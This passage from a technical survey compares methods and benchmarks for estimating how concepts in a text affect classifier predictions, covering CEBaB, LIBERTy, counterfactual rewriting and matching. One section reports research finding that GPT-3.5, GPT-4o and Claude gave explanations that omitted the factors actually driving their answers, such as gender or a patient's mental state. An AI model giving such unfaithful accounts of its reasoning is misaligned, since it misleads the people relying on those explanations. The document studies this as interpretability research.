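Double rewriting can cause errors when the original value is unclear. One answer in Reber and colleagues' data introduced bouillabaisse, a fish soup, as a "great example" but was labeled as negative in sentiment. GPT-4o changed the description to "wonderful" in the first rewrite and "disappointing" in the second. The single rewrite gives an effect of 0.002, and the double rewrite gives 0.052 because it compares praise with criticism that was not in the original. Reber and colleagues avoid datasets where this happens often. In CEBaB, the second prompt would have to restore the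 exact original value, including "unknown".

The second assumption is also less plausible for a classifier that outputs probabilities, because fixing typos can hardly raise a probability that is already close to 1. The proof covers averages, and for a single text the unrequested changes cancel only if the rewriter makes the same ones both times. Double rewriting also cannot add changes that the rewriter missed, such as easing a sore throat when the cough improves. Reber and colleagues did not test it on CEBaB, so its benefit for individual concept effects there is unknown.

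### Comparing effects with the reasons a model gives

Rewriting a question can test a language model's explanations of its own answers without access to the model's weights. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and left the rest unchanged, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70%. It cited skills and age in its explanations but never gender.

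They turned this comparison into a general procedure:

1. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and writes versions in which one concept has a different value or is missing.
2. The explained model answers each version 50 times and gives its reasons.
3. A concept's effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after the edit. This measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical.
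4. GPT-4o judges how often the explanations present the concept as a reason.
5. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often the explanations cite them.

Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution. Matton and colleagues therefore fitted one statistical model to all the questions, assuming that concepts of the same kind, such as social identity, have effects of similar size. They used 30 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 30 from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The table gives the scores with 90% credible intervals.

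| Explained model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much for a reliable ranking, and all three models are now old. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always declined to choose. Its explanations cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, but never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training that the explanations do not mention.

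In a medical question about a patient who had collapsed, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. Claude always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

These effects come from single rewrites, so unrequested changes by GPT-4o could inflate them. A swap that changes no other words, as in the nursing question, avoids this problem. Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated concepts cause difficulty. If a model can infer a deleted symptom from one that remains, removing either alone may have little effect even though the model relies on both. The divergence also has no sign, so it can't show which answer a concept favours.

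### Chains of rewrites

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, June 2026) instead uses rewriting to build a graph of how a model's judgments about concepts depend on each other and lead to its prediction. Ordinary texts contain too few combinations of concepts to determine such a graph, so the rewrites add more combinations.

The explained model itself labels the texts, proposes concepts that distinguish the classes, and records which classes each concept supports in each text. Each training text then starts a chain of 11 steps, and at each step the same model tries to change each concept in turn. For example, it might remove a patient's sensitivity to light so that the text supports migraine less. A program accepts the rewrite if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did. Otherwise the model gets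 feedback and up to five more attempts. A causal discovery algorithm then infers the graph from the accepted texts.

This acceptance test also addresses the problem of unrequested changes, but it only detects changes in listed concepts, so corrected typos would pass. The model also judges its own rewrites, so it may miss a concept in the new version that it misread in the original. RATE doesn't need a list of possible side effects, but it assumes that they cancel out.

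The researchers tested the graphs for Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b on disease detection, film reviews and choosing the better of two answers. For each graph, they predicted the model's output from the concepts shown as its direct causes, then did the same with other sets of concepts. In all nine combinations of model and task, the direct causes gave more accurate predictions than the other sets averaged, by 2 to 8 percentage points. For gpt-oss-20b on disease detection, the accuracy was 67% against 59%.

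This test is fairly easy because the alternatives exclude any set that contains all the direct causes. Good prediction is also weak evidence of causation when concepts are correlated. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues do not estimate the size of any concept's effect, but one could do so by running the explained model on each accepted rewrite and its original text, then subtracting the outputs.

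## What the CEBaB results say about each attribute

Abraham and colleagues tested the seven methods on BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, each trained to predict ratings under three label schemes. The five-class scheme uses the star ratings as they are. The three-class scheme counts one or two stars as negative, three as neutral, and four or five as positive. The two-class scheme leaves out three-star reviews. All results are averages over five random seeds.

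The next table gives the errors for BERT with five classes. The random explainer, a baseline, returns the difference between two random probability vectors.

| Explainer | L2 distance | Cosine distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Approx | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| CONEXP | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| S-Learner | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| TCAV | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
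| ConceptSHAP | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| CausaLM | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| INLP | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The S-Learner, INLP and Approx each have the lowest error on one of the three distances. ConceptSHAP has the worst L2 distance but the third-best norm difference, because its estimates have plausible sizes but unreliable directions.

### How the choice of distance changes the ranking

The winners also change with the label scheme, as the next table shows for all four explained models.

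| Scheme | Lowest L2 distance | Lowest cosine distance | Lowest norm difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes | S-Learner on all four | INLP on BERT and RoBERTa; Approx and S-Learner tied on GPT-2 and LSTM | Approx on three; S-Learner on GPT-2 |
| Three classes | Approx on BERT; TCAV and INLP tied on RoBERTa; S-Learner and TCAV tied on GPT-2; CausaLM on LSTM | S-Learner on all four, tied with Approx on RoBERTa | Approx on all four, tied with S-Learner on GPT-2 |
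| Two classes | Approx on all four | CONEXP on all four | Approx on all four |

Gat and colleagues left the other 2022 methods out of their comparison, saying that Approx had outperformed them. Approx nearly always does better on norm difference, but the S-Learner has a lower L2 distance on every five-class model. When the three distances are averaged for five classes, Approx comes first on BERT and RoBERTa, and the S-Learner comes first on GPT-2 and the LSTM.

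A simple case shows why Approx and the S-Learner do well on different distances. Suppose a classifier predicts two stars with probability 1 for a group of reviews that share the same concept labels. When the food is improved, it predicts three stars for a third of them, four for another third and five for the rest, again with probability 1. Approx uses a random review with the desired labels in place of the edited one, so its estimate always has the right length but often points to the wrong rating. The S-Learner averages the three outcomes, so its estimate is a shorter vector.

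| Explainer | L2 distance | Norm difference |
|---|---|---|
| Approx | 0.94 | 0 |
| S-Learner | 0.82 | 0.26 |

If this explanation is right, averaging several matches should improve Approx mainly on L2 distance. Gat and colleagues found that using ten matches instead of one lowered Approx's L2 distance on BERT from 0.81 to 0.68, but its norm difference only from 0.45 to 0.43. Much of the S-Learner's advantage in L2 distance may therefore come from averaging, which users of Approx can do too.

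With two classes, the predicted probabilities always sum to one, so an effect can only point towards "positive" or "negative". Each estimate from CONEXP or Approx therefore has a cosine distance of 0 if its direction is right and 2 if it is wrong. CONEXP's average of 0.64 on BERT means that its estimates had the wrong direction for 32% of the test pairs. Approx averaged 0.75, which means about 38% were wrong.

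With more classes, Approx generally gets better on cosine distance and CONEXP gets worse, a trend that Abraham and colleagues left for further analysis. Approx may do worse with two classes because many edits leave the predicted class unchanged, and cosine distance counts a shift in probability from 0.990 to 0.991 as heavily as a complete reversal. Approx compares two unrelated reviews, so the sign of such a tiny difference is close to arbitrary. CONEXP may do better with two classes because it returns the same direction for every review with the same change, which is usually right when there are only two directions. With five classes, the right direction depends on the rating the review started with, so one vector fits fewer reviews.

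### Estimates close to zero

TCAV's L2 distance and norm difference are nearly equal, as they would be if it always returned zero. Its estimates may therefore be close to zero, but this is an inference from the errors because the published results don't include the estimates' lengths.

TCAV's cosine distance on BERT is 1.00, the same as random guessing. If its estimates are shorter than the measured effects, and point in exactly the right direction for half of the test pairs and exactly the wrong direction for the other half, the average L2 distance equals the length of the measured effects. The norm difference is that length minus the length of the estimates. The gap between the two scores is then the length of the estimates, which for BERT is 0.82 − 0.78 = 0.04. Assuming instead that the estimates are perpendicular to the measured effects gives almost the same answer.

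| Explained model, five classes | TCAV, L2 | TCAV, norm difference | S-Learner, L2 | Approx, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| RoBERTa | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The gap is at most 0.08 for every model and label scheme. Two other results point to similar average effect lengths. On the five-class LSTM, CausaLM's L2 distance and norm difference are both 0.76 and its cosine distance is 1.00, so its estimated effects were probably also close to zero. Wu and colleagues also tested untrained copies with swapped slots, whose outputs should change little. These scored 0.80 and 0.76 on BERT, and 0.84 and 0.83 on RoBERTa.

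Small estimates are plausible for TCAV because its derivative is proportional to the length of the concept vector, which doesn't measure the size of the concept's effect. Small estimates would also explain why TCAV's norm difference is much better than that of random guessing with two classes but worse with five. The average effect on BERT grows from about 0.3 with two classes to about 0.8 with five, while TCAV's estimates stay near zero.

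If TCAV's L2 distance is roughly what a method would score by always estimating zero effect, the five-class results look weak. The S-Learner improves on TCAV by only 6% to 12%, while Approx roughly matches it on BERT and RoBERTa and does worse on the other two models. With three classes, no method clearly beats TCAV on any model. CausaLM ranks first only once in the whole comparison, with an L2 distance of 0.53 on the three-class LSTM, and it apparently did so by estimating almost no effect, since its norm difference is 0.52 and its cosine distance is 1.00.

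With two classes, Approx clearly beats zero, with an L2 distance of 0.19 on BERT compared with about 0.30. CONEXP scores 0.51, which is much worse than zero, but a correct average could do almost as badly. Suppose that better food reverses the verdict on one review in five and leaves the other four unchanged. A complete reversal has a length of 1.41, so the average effect has a length of 0.28. Returning zero for every review gives an average error of 0.2 × 1.41 = 0.28. Returning the true average gives

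0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × (1.41 − 0.28) = 0.45

A high ICaCE error therefore doesn't rule out an accurate estimate of the average effect.

### Explainer complexity

Larger explainers were not more accurate. CausaLM, which trains a network as large as the explained model, had a higher L2 distance on five-class BERT than Approx and CONEXP, which fit no explainer model. The best L2 distance (0.74, from the S-Learner) and the worst (1.25, from ConceptSHAP) both came from linear methods, so linearity doesn't predict accuracy either.

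CausaLM is the only large explainer here, and it can represent only the removal of a concept, so its results can't show that complexity is harmful. The Causal Proxy Models are just as large and did much better after training on counterfactual outputs.

### Model access and information at test time

The three methods that use only the explained model's outputs generally did better than the four that need its weights or training procedure. On five-class BERT, the three output-only methods had cosine distances from 0.61 to 0.72. TCAV and ConceptSHAP have access to the model's activations and gradients, but neither predicted the direction of effects better than chance.

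However, the output-only methods also received concept values at test time, which the other four methods did not. Abraham and colleagues think this is why Approx and the S-Learner outperformed most of the others. The next table averages the five-class cosine distances within each group.

| Information at test time | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (four methods) | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
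| Current and target values (CONEXP) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Target value and predicted labels (Approx, S-Learner) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.64 |

More information is associated with lower error on every model. The order is the same for norm difference, and for L2 distance except on the LSTM, where CONEXP ties with the average of Approx and the S-Learner. None of the other four attributes is as consistently related to accuracy.

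The missing target value can't fully explain TCAV's failure. For switches and removals, the review already indicates the likely direction, so only additions are unpredictable. As with CausaLM, that would account for a cosine distance of about 0.3, but TCAV's is 1.00. Much of the rest probably comes from TCAV's concept vectors, which separate reviews that mention a concept from reviews that don't.

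Gat and colleagues test the concept labels more cleanly. Approx is the same as their random match, except that it also matches the predicted labels of the other three concepts. Adding the labels lowered the L2 distance by 15% to 17% on all five models they explained, for example from 0.96 to 0.81 on BERT. Cosine distance fell by only 0.01 to 0.05. The labels therefore help, but it is unclear from this test whether that is because they reduce confounding, because they make the substitute more similar to the original review, or both.

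An explainer can get a respectable score without using the explained model's outputs. Wu and colleagues built one from human star ratings alone, by averaging the difference in ratings between reviews that differed in one concept label. On BERT, its L2 distance was 0.81, its cosine distance 0.72 and its norm difference 0.62, practically the same as CONEXP's. BERT learned from similar ratings, so people's reactions to bad service already predict much of BERT's reaction. An explainer has to do better than this to show that it has captured anything specific to the model.

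### Counterfactual representations

INLP and CausaLM are the two methods that alter an internal vector to represent the text without the concept, but their results have little in common. INLP has the lowest cosine distance on five-class BERT and RoBERTa, at 0.59 and 0.58, which seems impressive for a method without test-time labels. But its norm differences, 0.73 and 0.81, are worse than those of random guessing. They are also close to its L2 distances, which suggests that INLP usually moved the output in roughly the right direction but much too little.

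Even the good cosine distances are less informative than they appear. INLP, CausaLM and Approx all subtract the original output from a new one. Wu and colleagues showed, using a random training review, that this subtraction alone can produce a good cosine distance. CONEXP and the S-Learner don't do this subtraction, so they can't benefit from it.

INLP failed on GPT-2, with a cosine distance of 1.00 under all three label schemes. Its five-class L2 distance was 0.72, higher than the 0.68 that TCAV got with near-zero estimates, so INLP did change the output, but in directions unrelated to the measured effects. CausaLM had a cosine distance of 0.82 on the same model, so altering GPT-2's representation can work to some extent. The cause of INLP's failure is unclear, but its linear separators may have fitted GPT-2's activations poorly. TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which use the same kind of separator,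 also had cosine distances of 1.00 on GPT-2, but they did no better on the other models.

### Confounder control

The S-Learner and CausaLM are the two methods that control for confounders. Their L2 distances on five-class BERT differ widely, at 0.74 and 0.86 respectively. Comparing each with a similar method that lacks this control is more informative than comparing them with each other.

The S-Learner's closest counterpart is CONEXP, which also uses only outputs and labels. The S-Learner has a lower L2 distance and norm difference in all twelve combinations of model and label scheme. Its cosine distance is also lower in the eight combinations with three or five classes, but CONEXP's is slightly lower with two classes. The S-Learner's lower errors are consistent with a benefit from confounder control, but it also adjusts its estimate to the review's other labels, which would help even if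 the concepts were unrelated.

CausaLM's closest counterpart is INLP. On five-class BERT, CausaLM is better on norm difference and worse on the other two distances, and on GPT-2 it is worse only on L2 distance. The two methods differ in many ways besides confounder control, including whether they retrain the encoder, so this comparison provides little evidence about confounding.

ICaCE error may be a poor test of confounder control. Wu and colleagues also averaged BERT's output differences over pairs of reviews with the same labels for the other three concepts, which should remove most of the confounding from those concepts. The result scored 0.81, 0.72 and 0.62, almost the same as CONEXP. Averages over human-written edits, which have even less confounding, scored about the same, at 0.80, 0.69 and 0.64. These averages pool all starting values of the concept, so they lose some information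 that CONEXP has, which could hide part of the benefit of controlling for confounders. Still, most of the error seems to come from differences between individual reviews, which no group average can capture.

A test of average effects would be more sensitive to bias, because averaging cancels individual differences but leaves the bias. Abraham and colleagues define an error measure for average effects but did not score the explainers on it. Researchers could also use CEBaB to test for confounders beyond the four concepts, because the released data files include each restaurant's price tier, cuisine and region. For example, adding the price tier to the S-Learner's regression would show whether leaving it out distorts the estimate for food.

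### Closeness to the explained model

Abraham and colleagues were struck that a simple baseline beat most of the published methods, and they called the results "starkly negative". They suggest that success may depend on "a tight connection to the original model". Approx runs the original model on another review and INLP edits the original model's vectors, while CausaLM trains a new model. They also propose extending INLP to use the target value and concept labels, which might let it outperform Approx.

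Several results count against closeness to the original model as a general explanation. TCAV takes its gradients directly from that model and still performs at chance. The S-Learner replaces the model with a regression on four labels, yet it has the best five-class L2 distances. INLP is as closely connected to GPT-2 as to BERT, but it works only on BERT.

The cosine distances that inspired the idea have another explanation, since both INLP and Approx subtract the original output. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, a proxy that started from random weights and barely learned to predict ratings had a cosine distance of 0.52 on BERT, lower than that of either method. Closeness may still matter for CausaLM, whose estimates include any unrelated differences between its two models.

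### Limits of seven methods and one task

Seven methods are too few to separate the effects of five attributes. Model access and test-time information vary together, and CausaLM is the only method that has a large explainer or repeats the model's training. Later methods fill some of these gaps. Causal Proxy Models start from the explained model's weights and also receive the target value. They beat the S-Learner even when trained on sampled pairs instead of human edits. So a method can have access to the weights and still produce good estimates, and the failures of TCAV and ConceptSHAP must have other causes.

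Abraham and colleagues had to adapt TCAV, ConceptSHAP and CausaLM to produce a signed effect for a single review, so the CEBaB scores are for these adapted versions. Poor scores don't show that the original methods fail at their original tasks.

All the results come from one task. Toker and colleagues criticise CEBaB for its short, simple texts and for having only four concepts, none of which influences another. This causal graph favours methods that hold every other concept fixed, as Approx and the S-Learner do. If some concepts were mediators, holding them fixed would remove part of the total effect.

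## LIBERTy: a test with generated counterfactuals and richer causal graphs

Toker and colleagues released LIBERTy in January 2026. It replaces CEBaB's crowdworkers with equations that specify how the concepts depend on each other and a language model that writes the counterfactual text. Changing one concept can therefore change several others before the model writes the text.

### How LIBERTy produces a counterfactual

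A structural causal model is a causal graph with an equation for every variable. Each equation combines the variable's direct causes with a random noise term, which represents everything the graph leaves out. In the CV-screening dataset, for example, education has four levels, coded from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate:

education = round(0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise)

A program draws the concept values in order, from causes to effects, and records the noise. GPT-4o then uses the values, without seeing the graph, to write a job applicant's personal statement. It also receives a persona, such as a biotech analyst with a certain motivation and a family anecdote, and a template for the statement's structure, both generated by Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o runs at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next word and would write nearly the same story every time without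 the personas and templates.

The counterfactual follows a three-step procedure from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: find the noise that led to the original concept values. LIBERTy has already recorded it.
2. Action: set the studied concept to its target value.
3. Prediction: recalculate every concept that depends on it, using the same noise, and have GPT-4o write a new text with the same persona and template.

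In this example, a Hispanic woman is aged 33 to 44, so her race and age group are coded 1 and her gender is coded 0. The assumed noise is 0.4 for education, 0.5 for work experience and 0.1 for certificates. The table shows the result of changing her gender to male under LIBERTy's equations.

| Concept | Equation before rounding | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise | 1.2: bachelor's degree | 1.6: master's degree |
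| Work experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise | 1.3: 6–10 years | 1.6: 11–25 years |
| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise | 0.4: no | 0.7: yes |

GPT-4o would then write a statement for a man with a master's degree, more experience and a certificate. The measured effect of gender is the difference between the explained model's outputs on the two statements, so it is a total effect that includes gender's influence through the mediators.

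With different noise, the same change might affect nothing else. If the education noise were 0.1, the two values would be 0.9 and 1.3, which both round to a bachelor's degree. The equations imply that changing gender from female to male raises the education level of about 39% of applicants and changes nothing else for the rest.

Among Hispanic women aged 33 to 44 with a bachelor's degree, about 45% would get a master's degree in the counterfactual, but the text doesn't show which ones. Even an explainer with access to every equation could only average over the two possibilities, so some of the error in LIBERTy's scores is unavoidable.

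### Three datasets with confounders and mediators

The explained model has to predict one of three classes in each dataset.

| Dataset | Text | Predicted label | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview between a nurse and a personnel officer | No, verbal or physical violence | 7 | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 | 932 |
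| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 8 | 998 |

The texts average between 311 and 351 words. In the violence dataset, which Toker and colleagues adapted from a study of nurses in Minnesota, race influences a nurse's department, licence and seniority as well as the risk of violence. Race therefore confounds the department's effect, and the department mediates part of race's effect. One published counterfactual changes a nurse's gender from male to female, which also moves the nurse from a psychiatric department to intensive care.

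In the disease dataset, the label causes the concepts, which is the reverse of the usual direction. The label therefore confounds every pair of symptoms. Only light sensitivity and nasal congestion influence another symptom, and both influence headache. Changing any of the other five symptoms leaves the remaining concepts unchanged.

The equations simplify the world considerably. For example, the one for education treats race as a scale from 0 to 3. Toker and colleagues respond that an explainer should describe the model it explains, whether or not that model learned from realistic data. This is a good defence of using the scores to test explainers, but it is no reason to expect methods to rank the same on data with a different causal structure.

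### The order-faithfulness score

Gat and colleagues defined order-faithfulness as a requirement that an explainer either meets or fails. LIBERTy turns it into a score between 0 and 1. For a single text, the local version compares the explainer's ranking of concept changes with their ranking by measured effect.

The global version ranks whole concepts. A concept's true importance is the sum of the absolute CaCE values over all classes, averaged over the possible changes. Seven concepts form 21 pairs, so an explainer that orders 20 pairs correctly scores 20/21 ≈ 0.95. A random ordering scores 0.5 on average.

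LIBERTy also reports ICaCE error, averaged over the three distances. A rough baseline is the error of an explainer that returns tiny vectors in random directions. In the violence dataset, when a concept changes, the absolute changes in the three class probabilities of DeBERTa, a text encoder similar to BERT, add up to 0.69 on average. This corresponds to an effect length of about 0.45. The baseline explainer would have a cosine distance of about 1 and score about 0.45 on the other two measures, so its average error would be about 0.63. For DeBERTa on disease detection, where the effects are smaller, the baseline is about 0.54.

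### Results for individual predictions

Toker and colleagues explained three fine-tuned models (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters) and two models that received only a prompt (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o). The explainers had 500 labelled texts per dataset. Each matching method averaged the outputs of its three best matches.

Fine-tuned matching compares texts using a DeBERTa encoder trained to predict the task label. ConVecs, a new method, predicts the probabilities of all the concept values, joins them into one vector and finds the candidate with the most similar vector. Approx requires the predicted concept values to match exactly, but allows one mismatch if no exact match exists. This is a serious restriction in LIBERTy because the CV concepts alone have 3,456 possible combinations of values, compared with 81 in CEBaB.

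The next table gives the error on each dataset, where lower is better, and the average order-faithfulness, where higher is better.

| Method | Error, violence | Error, disease | Error, CV | Average error | Average order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
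| Sentence-encoder matching | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching with untuned DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | – | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | 0.46 |

LEACE's average covers only disease detection and the three fine-tuned models. On the same dataset and models, rewriting has an error of 0.59 and an order-faithfulness of 0.47, so the gap between the two methods is smaller than the gap between their averages. LEACE's error ranges from 0.46 on T5 to 0.87 on Qwen2.5.

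LEACE's poor result may partly reflect how the researchers applied it. According to their description, they calculated the erasure from the model's final-layer vectors but applied it at the embedding layer, where the text first enters the network. If so, LEACE's guarantee did not hold for the vectors it altered.

### Ranking concepts for a whole model

The global scores below are averages of the published scores for each explained model.

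| Method | Violence | Disease | CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned matching | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| ConVecs | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Approx | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LEACE | – | 0.62 | – |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

ConVecs comes much closer to fine-tuned matching here than on individual predictions. Rewriting ties with Approx on violence, probably because many of its errors cancel when averaged over texts.

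ConceptSHAP did worse than a random ordering on all three datasets. Toker and colleagues ran it only on the fine-tuned models, with TCAV's concept vectors. It also credits concepts that merely correlate with an influential one, which can happen often in LIBERTy because its causal graphs are more connected.

A method can score well on average and still misrank an important concept. When GPT-4o screened CVs, the three concepts with the largest effects were work experience, education and race. Fine-tuned matching put age in the top three instead of race, and rewriting put socioeconomic status there. An auditor who used either method and looked only at the top three would have missed the role of race.

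### Why rewriting lost its lead

On CEBaB, rewriting was far more accurate than any matching method whose candidates did not include the human edits. Toker and colleagues argue that this is because people and language models both make small edits to the original. If so, CEBaB would measure how well a method imitates human editing. In LIBERTy, the counterfactuals, the test texts and the matching candidates all come from the same equations, which a rewriting model has no access to.

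Results from Gat and colleagues support one part of this explanation. Rewriting also performed best in their test, which used GPT-4's edits of tweets as the reference. It has therefore done well when the reference was an edit and badly when a model wrote the reference from scratch.

The claim that rewriting fails because it misses the causal mechanism fits the results less well. Rewriting does worst on disease detection, but it should do best there if this were the main problem, since five of the seven symptoms affect no other concept and a small edit is the right counterfactual. Its error on DeBERTa is 0.63, above the baseline of about 0.54 for tiny random estimates. Approx, which tries to hold every other concept fixed, also ignores the effects that pass through mediators, yet it beats rewriting on all three datasets.

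Rewriting scores only 0.10 on order-faithfulness for Llama on disease detection. Unrelated errors would give about 0.5, so a score this low suggests a systematic problem. Ties could cause it if the scoring counts them as failures. The prompt's instruction to keep confounders unchanged could also cause it, because the confounder in this dataset is the disease itself. A model that has to remove light sensitivity but preserve a migraine might emphasise the other signs of migraine, which would defeat the purpose of the edit.

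The change of author could also affect the results. GPT-4o wrote the originals, the reference counterfactuals and the candidates for matching, but Gemini wrote the rewrites. The predictions of a classifier trained on GPT-4o's prose may therefore change because of Gemini's style as well as the changed concept. The double rewriting that Reber and colleagues proposed could test this, because Gemini would then have written both texts in the comparison. Another simple test would be to have GPT-4o do the rewriting.

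Averaging may also explain part of rewriting's 0.10 disadvantage against Approx, if rewriting used only one text. LIBERTy's matching methods average three substitutes, and on CEBaB, averaging several substitutes helped matching more than it helped rewriting.

### Four prompts for the rewriter

Toker and colleagues used the three fine-tuned models to compare four prompts on CV screening. The prompts differ in the information they give Gemini about the other concepts.

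| Prompt | Information about the other concepts | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Change | Leave everything else unchanged | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Fix All | See below | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Fix Confounders | Names the confounders and forbids changing them | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mediators and Confounders | Also names the mediators, which may change | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The January 2026 preprint describes the last prompt as the best and uses it in all other experiments. But Fix All has lower error and higher order-faithfulness on each of the three models.

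It is also unclear what instructions Gemini received under Fix All. The method is described as holding all other concepts fixed, but the printed prompt lists all the concepts and tells Gemini that some may need adjusting because they depend on the changed one. The best results came from letting Gemini work out the dependencies itself if the printed prompt was used, or from ignoring the mediators if the description was followed. These two interpretations would lead to opposite advice for users.

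Choosing Fix All would not have changed the overall ranking, because its error of 0.54 is well above Approx's 0.40 and fine-tuned matching's 0.28 on the same dataset and models. The small differences between the prompts are further evidence that mediators are not the main problem with rewriting.

### Fine-tuned matching and model access

The other major disagreement with CEBaB is that fine-tuned matching succeeded in LIBERTy. In CEBaB, a sentence encoder trained on the star ratings did no better than random matching, probably because it selected reviews with the same rating, which made the estimated effects too small.

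The tasks may explain the difference. A model can often predict a star rating from words such as "terrible" without identifying whether they describe the food or the waiter. In LIBERTy, the nurse's age, department and seniority contribute to the label separately, so the encoder has to recognise each of them. If it represents them in different directions, all the candidates with the target gender share the same gender component, and the closest candidate will tend to be similar in age, department and seniority. The error of 0.11 on DeBERTa in the violence dataset shows that the estimates were not simply close to zero.

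But the matching encoder also uses the DeBERTa architecture. The next table compares matching errors, averaged over the three datasets, with and without training on the task label.

| Explained model | Untuned DeBERTa matching | Fine-tuned DeBERTa matching |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| T5 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.48 |

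Fine-tuning the encoder reduces the error most when the explained model is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa. Two networks with the same architecture probably learn similar representations when trained on the same task, so the matching encoder may partly substitute for access to the explained model's activations. Fine-tuning helps less with T5 and Qwen2.5, which learned the same task with different architectures, and hardly at all with Llama, which had no training on the task.

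Repeating the experiment with a fine-tuned T5 as the matching encoder would test this explanation. If it is right, T5 should replace DeBERTa as the model with the lowest error. Until then, 0.48 is a better guide than the average of 0.34 for explaining a proprietary model. On CV screening, rewriting was more accurate than fine-tuned matching for GPT-4o, with an error of 0.43 against 0.50.

### How well the references isolate a concept

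LIBERTy controls the concept values exactly, but it has less control over the text. In one published pair of CVs, only the applicant's socioeconomic status is meant to differ, changing from low to medium. Both CVs describe a 41-year-old Black woman with nine years of experience in digital marketing, but the new version adds that she has led teams and raised client engagement. A screening model that rewards leadership will respond to these additions, and the benchmark will count the response as an effect of socioeconomic status.

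This can happen even at temperature zero. Identical prompts then give the same text, but a changed prompt can lead to a different word early on, and everything after that word may differ. A crowdworker's edit, by contrast, leaves most of the sentence unchanged.

The size of the problem seems to depend on the explained model. T5's output on CVs changes by only 0.07 when volunteering changes (again the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities). This figure includes any reaction to the rewording, so the rewording cannot have had much effect on T5 in those pairs. Llama's results on workplace violence are more worrying, because its output changes by 0.21 to 0.23 for each of the seven concepts, from gender to seniority, which suggests that it was reacting mainly to the rewording. No explainer could predict those reactions from the concepts, and most of the matching methods had an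 order-faithfulness close to 0.5 for Llama on this dataset.

Toker and colleagues report that Llama and GPT-4o are less sensitive to demographic concepts than the fine-tuned models, and attribute this to training that discourages bias. The workplace violence results complicate this finding. Llama was just as insensitive to a nurse's department, and GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than any of the other four models did.

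Human annotators rated how plausibly the two texts in each of 312 pairs came from the same person in parallel worlds, giving an average score of 4.44 out of 5. They also found that the texts expressed 94% of the concept values overall, but only 85% in the CVs. When a CV omits a concept, changing the concept's value may not visibly change the text.

### What the model would have written

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a true counterfactual for text from a language model. A model that samples its words makes random choices, and one view is that the counterfactual should repeat them. Ravfogel and colleagues do this by writing each choice as

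next word = the word v with the highest value of score(v) + noise(v)

They infer noise values that are consistent with the original text and reuse them after the intervention. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) argues that working with individual tokens (words or word fragments) can make the counterfactual inconsistent in meaning. Once the two texts diverge, the noise that helped select the twentieth word of one may help select an unrelated word in the other.

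*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) defines the counterfactual more simply, as whatever the model generates when it runs again on the changed prompt, whether or not the model samples its words.

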